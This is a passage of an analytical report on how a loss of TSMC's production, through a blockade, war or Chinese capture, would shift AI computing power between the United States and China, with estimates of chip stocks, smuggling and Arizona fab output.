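# How losing TSMC would change the balance of AI power between the United States and China

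## What TSMC makes and what losing it could mean

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is by far the largest foundry, a company that makes computer chips to other firms' designs. Its factories, or fabs, make nearly all the processors on which American companies train and run their leading AI models. China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and has never ruled out taking the island by force. China makes its own AI chips, but they are weaker and far fewer, and US export controls keep the best foreign chips and chipmaking tools out of its reach. A war or blockade that stopped TSMC would therefore seem to reduce the American supply of AI computing power much more than the Chinese supply, which might shrink the American lead in AI. Whether it did would depend on what exactly stopped and for how long, how many chips each country already owned, and how one measures the lead.

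### How an AI chip gets made

Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the world's AI chips, and Huawei designs the leading Chinese line, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware. Outside firms often help with design. Broadcom works with Google on its TPU chips, and Epoch AI names Marvell and Alchip as partners on Amazon's Trainium. The four American companies send their finished designs to TSMC instead of making the AI chips themselves.

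TSMC then builds up the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) lists the other inputs as design software from Britain or the United States, high-purity wafers, and light-sensitive coatings and speciality chemicals from a handful of largely Japanese suppliers. The industry names each generation of the technology, or process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. TSMC's 5-nanometre node fits about 185 million transistors on a square millimetre and its 3-nanometre node about 315 million, according to Yadav and Reason's report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Leading AI chips use nodes in this range. TSMC cuts the finished wafer into pieces called dies.

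An AI chip needs both a processor die and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the die and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. They ship the stacks to TSMC, which joins memory and processor dies on a thin sheet of silicon wiring. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the parts.

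Last, contract manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers. Taiwanese firms lead here too, though they also have plants in Mexico and the United States. Hon Hai (Foxconn) assembles Nvidia's GB300 systems and has brought in robots to raise the success rate, according to a headline beside Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

TSMC does two of these steps, and they are not equally hard to replace. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took most of the rest. After a loss, AI companies could outbid phone makers for the remaining wafers, so a small surviving fab might supply many AI chips. Packaging has no similar reserve, because the same four companies already take 80–85% of CoWoS capacity. HBM is the scarcest part today, and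 all three makers are effectively sold out, but without TSMC the memory would go unused because there would be no processors to attach it to.

### How much of the market TSMC holds

TSMC took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, with 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's share had already risen from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). Advanced chips, those made at 7 nanometres and below, brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the 3-nanometre node alone brought in 33%, according to 박's *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (2026).

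Foundry revenue covers every kind of chip, though, so it understates American dependence on TSMC. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips, while DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) credits TSMC with over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI. The figures differ because the first uses 2024 capacity data and includes factories that could make any advanced processor, while the second counts AI chips that customers actually buy. The second is better for estimating AI computing power, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise reports that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

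TSMC's advantage in AI chips lies in making them in volume and packaging them, not in reaching the smallest node first. Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre products to market before TSMC, in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those products were a PC processor and a phone processor rather than AI chips.

TSMC's production is set to remain largely in Taiwan. Over the next few years the company plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants on the island and five or six abroad, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a report on its October earnings call.

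### The export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and loosened them in part later that year. Nvidia can now sell its more powerful H200 to China under licence. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* says these sales must not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers. The United States and several allies also restrict exports of EUV machines and other chipmaking equipment, processor dies and HBM. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new rules effectively closed that market. Because of the controls on equipment and components, Epoch AI notes, Huawei has to build its chips through a separate manufacturing chain, though smugglers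 still bring a good deal of foreign computing power into China.

### Four ways to lose TSMC

"Losing TSMC" can mean at least four things: a short interruption, the loss of Taiwan's fabs alone, the loss of all TSMC production, or China capturing the fabs. None of these is the most likely outcome. Bloomberg Economics laid out five scenarios for the next five years and judged higher tension without a major crisis to be the most likely. It gave low probabilities to both a full blockade and an invasion, but warned that the risk of conflict is rising.

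A short interruption is a blockade that lasts some months and leaves the fabs standing. China might initially call it something milder, such as a customs inspection of every ship bound for Taiwan. Taiwan could not export chips or import fuel, chemicals or parts. Bloomberg Economics models a year-long blockade to allow comparison with its other scenarios, but expects a real one to end much sooner. Chip inventories elsewhere would run out within weeks. If the fabs had stood idle, exports could take months to restart after the ships returned.

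TSMC could not then make up the lost output. Its fabs ran at 96.6% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). If a blockade lasted four months and the restart took another three, with no output in either, TSMC would lose seven months of production. Fabs that can raise their output by only about 3.5% would need more than sixteen years to recover it. New fabs would add capacity, but TSMC would have built those anyway. The blockade may also delay them, and in a fast-growing industry that delay would lose more output than the seven-month stoppage itself. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing power that the industry adds each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that trend continued but the whole schedule slipped by seven months, additions at any later date would be about 42% lower than without the delay.

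In the second case, Taiwan's fabs are out of production for years while TSMC's fabs abroad, especially those in Arizona, keep running. War is the obvious cause. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, and Bloomberg Economics thinks damage to the fabs may be unavoidable even with precise strikes. Even if the fabs survive, they might produce nothing, because cyberattacks could cut off power and water and engineers may be unwilling to come to work during a siege. Deliberate destruction or sabotage by Taiwan or the United States would also stop production.

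In the third case, the same events also stop the overseas fabs from supplying finished chips, because they depend on Taiwan to complete them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) wrote in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that processors made in Arizona would still have to go back to Taiwan until advanced packaging and research were fully in place in the United States, and that meaningful American independence was unlikely before 2030. The second and third cases are two ends of a range, and each packaging line that opens outside Taiwan moves the likely outcome of a war from the third towards the second.

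In the fourth case, China takes the fabs in working order. This could happen if Taiwan's defences collapsed quickly, which Bloomberg Economics thinks is probable if China attacked and the United States stayed out. China might not need to invade. Collins and Erickson imagine that in 2027, months of live-fire exercises frighten off shippers and their insurers, TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, and Chinese state-backed buyers offer to buy 51% of the company in return for safe passage. They think this is improbable but dangerous enough to plan for.

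### Would captured fabs run?

Most analysts think that if China seized TSMC's factories, it could not run them without foreign tools, parts, chemicals and staff, or at least not for long. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* explains that the factories rely on machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA that no one else can replace. These machines lay down microscopically thin films and find defects a few nanometres across. If the US government barred the companies from serving the factories, China could not maintain the equipment there, let alone keep up with competitors.

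Staff are a second weak point. Yadav and Reason doubt that the lithography machines would run properly for even a day without someone to manage them. Collins and Erickson add that workers could refuse to serve a Chinese-controlled company or quietly damage equipment, and that the work is so precise that even slight carelessness would ruin output. Even a fab that ran perfectly would still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

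Analysts disagree about whether foreign suppliers would refuse to serve a TSMC under Chinese control. The Council on Foreign Relations piece treats a cut-off as something the United States could simply order. Collins and Erickson are less sure, because the world would badly need TSMC's chips. Allied governments and powerful interests inside the United States might prefer supplying a Chinese-owned TSMC to going without, and China could encourage them by continuing to sell chips, even to American firms. Yadav and Reason likewise expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that governments could keep them effective. Doubts that China could keep captured fabs running therefore rest on the political assumption that a cut-off would hold. That assumption is weakest in a takeover without open war, because the fabs would be intact and customers would still want their chips.

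This possibility matters more to an estimate than its low odds suggest. Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, and TSMC made nearly all the rest. If China captured the fabs, ran them at a tenth of their former output and kept every chip, it would gain about 9% of the 2025 total. That is more than Huawei's whole share, and the chips would be better. A model of capture therefore needs separate inputs for the fraction of output that continues and the fraction of that output China keeps. If no output continues, capture has the same effect on chip supply as bombing Taiwan's fabs. If China keeps exporting, American supply falls less than in the second or third case, but Beijing can stop those exports.

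### The argument for destroying them

A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's quarterly proposed that Taiwan and the United States make and publicize a plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, so that Taiwan would be less tempting to seize and costly to hold. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later revived the idea and compared it to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940.

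The Council on Foreign Relations piece argues that the threat would not deter China, whose claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry and would be just as strong if the island were poor and agrarian. It adds that the threat would give Chinese propagandists proof that Washington sees Taiwan as a pawn. Yadav and Reason find the threat hard to believe, since Taiwan would be wrecking its own economy and perhaps removing one of America's reasons to come to its aid. They consider quiet sabotage of key equipment more credible. The photomasks that carry the circuit patterns, for example, are delicate to produce and easy to spoil.

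The plan has a further problem as a deterrent. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Chinese leaders who feared an unbeatable American lead in AI might move on Taiwan partly to stop the flow of chips to the United States, although political aims would still come first. Destroying the fabs would achieve that purpose, so it would not punish a government with that motive. Demolition would guarantee that China gains no chips from TSMC, but also that the United States gets none from Taiwan, and unlike an embargo on parts and tools, nobody could reverse it.

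### Three meanings of a narrower gap

Measuring how each case would affect the balance of computing power requires tracking each country's stock, the computing power it already owns, and its inflow, the computing power it adds each year. Analysts usually count both in H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The compute ratio is the American stock divided by the Chinese stock. The no-loss path is the path both stocks would have followed if TSMC had kept producing.

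People who say that losing TSMC would narrow the gap may mean that the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be lower than it is today, or that it would be lower than if TSMC were not lost. Or they may mean that the difference, American compute minus Chinese compute, would be smaller than it is today. A hypothetical example shows that these are separate claims. Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 10, and that two years later China has 20 whether or not TSMC is lost.

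| | US stock | Chinese stock | Compute ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Two years on, no loss | 400 | 20 | 20 | 380 |
| Two years on, much US supply survives | 240 | 20 | 12 | 220 |
| Two years on, little survives | 140 | 20 | 7 | 120 |
| Two years on, almost none survives | 105 | 20 | 5.25 | 85 |

If much of the supply survives, the ratio of the American lead rises from 10 today to 12, far below the 20 it would have reached without the loss of TSMC. It would be accurate to say either that the gap had widened or that losing TSMC had narrowed it. If little survives, the ratio falls to 7, which is lower than both today's ratio and the one expected without the loss, but the difference grows from 90 to 120. All three meanings agree only in the last row.

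As long as no chips wear out, the ratio falls below today's when the American stock grows by a smaller percentage than the Chinese stock. The difference shrinks only when the United States adds fewer units than China, which is a much stricter condition because the American stock is larger. If China adds 10 units, the United States must add 100 to hold the ratio at 10, but only 10 to hold the difference at 90. The ratio therefore falls whenever the difference shrinks, but it can also fall for years while the difference grows.

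Losing TSMC could also leave the United States with a larger relative lead than it would otherwise have had, because China buys some chips that TSMC makes. Suppose that with TSMC running, those purchases would have raised the Chinese stock to 50 after two years while the American stock reached 400, a ratio of 8. If TSMC instead stops and after two years the United States has 140 and China 15, the ratio is about 9.3. That is lower than today's 10, so the American lead has shrunk since the loss, but it is larger than it would have been had TSMC kept working.

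## Counting the AI chips each country already has

If TSMC stopped producing chips, the United States and China would still have the AI chips they already own. Any estimate of how the loss would affect each country therefore starts with how many chips it has on the day production stops. Neither government publishes such a count. Epoch AI has assembled the most complete public one from company accounts, customs records and satellite images. Other analysts borrow so heavily from Epoch AI's count that their agreement with it is little evidence that it is accurate.

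### The unit

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be useful, so Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. 8-bit operations are arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers, which are good enough for much AI work. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) counts Nvidia's B200 and B300 as about 2.5 each and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.76.

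### From sales to national shares

Chip designers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from its revenue. It takes the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for AI processors, works out which models Nvidia was shipping, and divides by estimated prices. It then compares the result with one of Nvidia's few public counts: 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the B200's by October 2025.

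Most AI chips cross at least one border between the factory and the data center, so customs records give a good idea of where they went, which sales figures don't show. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate each country's share and adds the chips that China makes for itself. Its October 2026 estimate is that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and the other 18% in the rest of the world. Chips from before 2022 hardly affect these shares because the total has grown so much since then.

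Customs data have two known weaknesses. The category that covers AI servers also covers ordinary ones, so analysts have to tell them apart by price. Countries also record the same shipment differently. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan logs an export to Malaysia while China logs an import of Taiwanese goods. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. They also believe the United States is the largest source of chips re-exported to China. If so, the American 72% may include some machines that have since left the country.

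The alternative, adding up known data centers, would miss too much computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The gaps are worse for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's list of computing clusters, warned that its figures for China were lower bounds because so little information is public.

### The world total

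Converting a country's share of the world's AI chips into a quantity requires a world total. The most recent explicit estimate is 20 million H100-equivalents, an Epoch AI figure quoted in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at over 15 million in January 2026. Epoch AI also describes 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

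Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes a surge in 2023. Epoch AI's Josh You calculated that quarterly sales have doubled every nine months since 2024, which is about 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at that rate too, so the slower figure is probably the better guide for 2026. The total would reach 50 million at the end of 2026 if it grew 2.5-fold from 20 million, or 73 million if it grew 3.3-fold from 22 million.

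A world total of 50 million is therefore a cautious assumption. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. That is about a tenth of the world's total stock at the end of 2025.

### Smuggled chips

Nvidia's sales figures already include the chips that smugglers take to China, so smuggling raises China's share of the world total but not the total itself. The number of smuggled chips is the largest uncertainty in the estimate for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

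The estimate combines two approaches. The first estimates how many chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI collected cases from indictments and investigative journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total for allegations that may be false or overstated, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of the smuggling is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%. This approach gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

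The second estimate is based on the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might move in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own shipments, which gave a total of about 700,000. It then averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the first.

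The two medians are close, but the evidence behind them is thin. Two cases account for almost 90% of the documented total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed appeared to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. An earlier estimate for ChinaTalk was 452,000, but it adds little independent support because it and the grey-market half of Epoch AI's work both build on the same 2024 study from the Center for a New American Security.

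Trade data at least confirm that the flow of smuggled chips to China is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The flow also seems to have continued through 2026. Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. OpenAI ran an estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, roughly twice Epoch AI's median estimate for a year earlier.

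These figures can also be used to check China's 10% share, which comes from customs data. Epoch AI describes the documented smuggling cases, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, as about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, so that legal and domestic supply was about 1.2 million. Adding the median smuggling estimate gives China about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, or 8 to 9% of the world's 22 million. The low and high smuggling estimates would give 7% and 13%, and the customs figure is well within that range. Adding smuggled chips to the customs figure would count at least some of them twice, because they already appear in Chinese import records.

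### One Chinese data center and one American

Estimates for individual sites offer a rough check on these uncertain national totals. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China, and its computing power has been estimated largely from satellite images. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on and around each building to work out how much power the computers inside could draw. One group of buildings had so few cooling towers that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four others had enough cooling for a combined 286 megawatts. Coloured blurs from spinning fans and a plume of vapour suggested that three buildings were running by August 2026.

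Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The method relies on estimates of Huawei's sales, so it cannot independently confirm them, but it does show that they are plausible, because the site would need only 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March.

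The largest American site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $79,000 | about $32,000 |

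The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*, and the last two are ratios of those figures. Colossus 2 has almost 14 times as much computing power as Huawei Horinger but uses less than six times as much electricity. China can build and power the data centers, but with Huawei's chips it gets much less computing out of each megawatt and each dollar.

The gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between these two sites. By Epoch AI's estimate of each country's share, the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, half the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so China's chips must be spread over many smaller sites. The gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger is not about to close, since Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents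 at Horinger in early 2028 and 1.8 million at Colossus 2 a year earlier.

### Where the chips are and who can use them

Epoch AI's 72% and 10% figures count chips by location. Counting by owner gives different shares because American companies build data centers all over the world. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Adding SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and every other American owner almost certainly brings the American share above 72%.

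A third way is to count chips by who uses them, which raises China's total. Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing power in foreign data centers, which US rules have generally allowed. According to the technology site ServerNews, the South China Morning Post put this remote use at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk includes rented chips in its count and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's computing power. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese firms may even build data centers in the United States and use them from China.

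If TSMC were lost, the chips that matter would be those each side could keep using. In a war over Taiwan, Washington could order American cloud companies to cut off their Chinese customers within days, and other governments might do the same. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government had already begun to restrict this access in peacetime, moving against both smuggling and foreign rentals in November 2026. American companies would probably keep using most of their own sites abroad, so a count by location is about right for China and somewhat low for the United States. In a short blockade, though, China might keep its rented chips for some time.

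*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in late 2026 while Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so these chips count as about 600,000 H100-equivalents. No one in China is using them at present, but if TSMC stopped producing, Beijing would have a strong reason to let them in.

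Sales data could overstate how many chips the United States already has. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia counts a chip as sold when it reaches the immediate customer, which can be a company that assembles servers. Many of these companies are Taiwanese, so some chips that sales data assign to American buyers could still be in Taiwan when a blockade begins.

### What the H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100-equivalent measures only a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic speed, but chips are often limited more by how fast they can move data. When a language model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so its speed depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the rate at which data travel between memory and processor. A B200 is worth about 3.3 Ascend 910Cs by arithmetic. It is worth slightly less than two by memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI's *Why China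 isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Counting bandwidth instead of arithmetic would therefore make a stock of 910Cs look at least 1.6 times as large relative to a stock of B200s.

For running AI agents, the American lead could well be larger than H100-equivalents show, even though the point above might suggest that they exaggerate it. Epoch AI has built an index of how well chips run agents, which takes in memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while arithmetic capacity alone grew 2.6-fold. The newest chips must therefore be much better at running agents than their H100-equivalents imply, and American companies own most of them.

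Actual performance is even harder to measure. Huawei has become China's main source of AI computing power by manufacturers' advertised speeds, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cautions that these ratings may not reflect real performance. Some of the capacity is also empty. Only about 76% of the racks in the Horinger area are occupied, a figure Epoch AI uses in its projections for the site.

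New chips take time to install in every country. If installation takes four months, as Cottier and Bye assume for Huawei, and the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, about a quarter of all the chips ever sold are not yet running. A starting stock should still include those that have left Taiwan, because their owners could install them even if TSMC were lost.

### The starting stocks

Applying shares of 72% and 10% to an assumed total of 50 million H100-equivalents gives the United States 36 million and China 5 million at the end of 2026, a compute ratio of 7.2. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects this ratio. Its two smuggling rows assume that smuggled chips make up the same share of China's stock as they did a year earlier.

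| Change | US stock (millions) | Chinese stock (millions) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 5 | 7.2 |
| World total of 70 million | 50 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Smuggling at the low estimate | 36 | 4 | 9 |
| Smuggling at the high estimate | 36 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| China keeps the chips it rents abroad | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| US can use every chip outside both countries | 45 | 5 | 9 |

An error in the estimated world total changes both countries' stocks by the same proportion, so the ratio of US to Chinese stock is more reliable than either figure alone. Reasonable ranges are 33 to 50 million for the United States, 3.5 to 7.5 million for China, and 5 to 10 for the ratio.

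Within that range, 5 million is probably too high for China. It had about 2 million at the end of 2025, so it would have had to add 3 million in a single year. The gigawatt figure from Nanos and colleagues suggests that smuggling might account for 0.7 million of that, and the H200s in Hong Kong might account for another 0.6 million if they are counted. The remaining 1.7 million would have to come from legal imports and Chinese manufacturers, but all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 came to only about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. A stock of 4 million would be easier to explain.

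The difference matters because adding the same number of chips increases a smaller stock by a larger percentage. If China adds 1 million H100-equivalents in a year, the United States has to add 7.2 million to hold the ratio steady when China starts from 5 million, but 9 million when it starts from 4 million. The estimates of 36 million for the United States and 5 million for China are convenient because they follow directly from the customs shares, but they slightly favor the conclusion that the American lead would survive. Calculations that use them are best repeated with 4 million for China.

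## What the United States could still produce

If the United States lost access to TSMC, its lead in computing power would depend on the chips already installed and on how many more it could make without Taiwan. At the end of 2026, it can make the processor dies for some leading AI chips, but it cannot turn them into finished chips. Dies from TSMC's Arizona fab still go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. That should begin to change in 2028, so losing TSMC in 2027 would do far more damage than losing it in 2030.

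### How each American chip depends on Taiwan

All the main American AI chips use TSMC's 5-nanometre or 3-nanometre families of nodes, or newer ones, but TSMC's one working fab in Arizona makes chips only in the 5-nanometre family. That family includes the "4-nanometre" node, an improved version of the 5-nanometre node.

| Chip | Node | Could Arizona make the dies today? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 5 nm family | Yes |
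| Nvidia B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 4 nm | Yes, and it already makes Blackwell dies |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 3 nm | No |
| Google TPUv7 | 3 nm | No |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 5 nm | Probably |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 3 nm | No |
| AMD MI325X | 5 nm | Most of them |
| AMD MI350 series | 3 nm | No |
| AMD MI455X | 2 nm and 3 nm | No |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | 3 nm, by early press reports | No |

The Arizona fab can therefore make the generation of chips that American companies are now replacing. Vera Rubin and TPUv7 already compete for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which have run at or above full capacity since late 2025, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security. Having more American chip designers has not reduced the dependence on TSMC. OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom, but also relies on TSMC to make it.

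Packaging makes the chips even more dependent on Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, virtually all high-end AI chips use CoWoS packaging. Nvidia's H100 generation, TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips use the simpler version, CoWoS-S, while Blackwell needs CoWoS-L, which is harder to make.

Server assembly is the easiest of the three steps to move. Taiwan's Wistron already has a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, with one line for Nvidia's GB300 boards and another for Vera Rubin, according to NVIDIA's *Built in Fort Worth*. Foxconn is building a factory in Houston, and Canada's Celestica builds many of Google's servers. But Vera Rubin has 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, and AMD's Helios relies on Wistron and two other Taiwanese firms, Wiwynn and Inventec, among others. Wiwynn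 also builds Trainium servers. The Texas plants would also still need finished chips.

### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It has since raised its planned investment to $265 billion for ten fabs and two packaging plants, but only the first fab makes chips today.

| Fab | Node | Status in December 2026 | Volume production |
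|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building finished, tools due to move in | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction, tools due September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | 2 nm and A16 | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth | Probably A14 or later | Ground broken on 4 December | No date |

A16 and A14 are TSMC's names for the generations after 2 nanometres. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) gives the dates for production, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) gives the dates for tools.

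A fab can still be years from volume production when its building is finished. TSMC completed the structure of the second fab in 2025, about two years before it expects to produce in volume there. Qualifying a production line can take up to a year after the tools are installed, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). On that timeline, the third fab could start production in late 2028, close to the early 2029 date that Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* calls reasonable.

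TSMC eventually wants its Arizona site to process at least 100,000 wafers a month. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) projects that the site will hold around 30% of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below once all the announced fabs are complete, but most of them have no completion date. For a loss of TSMC before about 2029, the estimate should count only the first fab and perhaps the second.

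TSMC's other foreign fabs would add little. The one in Kumamoto, Japan, makes 28- and 22-nanometre chips, and the one under construction in Dresden will make chips for cars and industry. A second Kumamoto fab could eventually make 3-nanometre chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) reported in June that construction had stalled. TSMC still listed the fab among its expansion projects in July.

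### How much computing power a wafer yields

Comparing a fab's output with the stocks of computing power requires converting wafers into H100-equivalents. Blackwell is the natural example because TSMC already makes it in Arizona.

The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is roughly

πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of the die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second removes the incomplete dies around the edge. A wafer 300 millimetres across and a die of 800 square millimetres give 88 minus 24, or about 65. Epoch AI also leaves out a 3-millimetre rim that fabs can't use, which brings the number down to 62. Blackwell's dies are close to the largest that lithography machines can print, 858 square millimetres, and at that size only 57 would fit.

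Some of these dies will be faulty. Epoch AI puts yields at advanced nodes between 50% and 85%, with large dies towards the bottom of that range. A 70% yield may therefore seem high for Blackwell's large dies, but Nvidia can switch off a few bad cores and still sell the die, and the Arizona Commerce Authority says yields in Arizona are comparable to those in Taiwan. Each Blackwell chip needs two good dies.

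Packaging ruins a few more chips. CoWoS-S has a yield of 95–99%, and CoWoS-L's is somewhat lower, so 95% is about the highest yield one should assume. Cottier and Bye calculated that a finished B200 or B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

| Input | Quick estimate | After checking | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dies per wafer | 65 | 62 | 57–65 |
| Share that work | 70% | 70% | 50–85% |
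| Dies per chip | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Share that survive packaging | 100% | 95% | 90–97% |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3–2.5 |
| **H100-equivalents per wafer** | **55** | **52** | |

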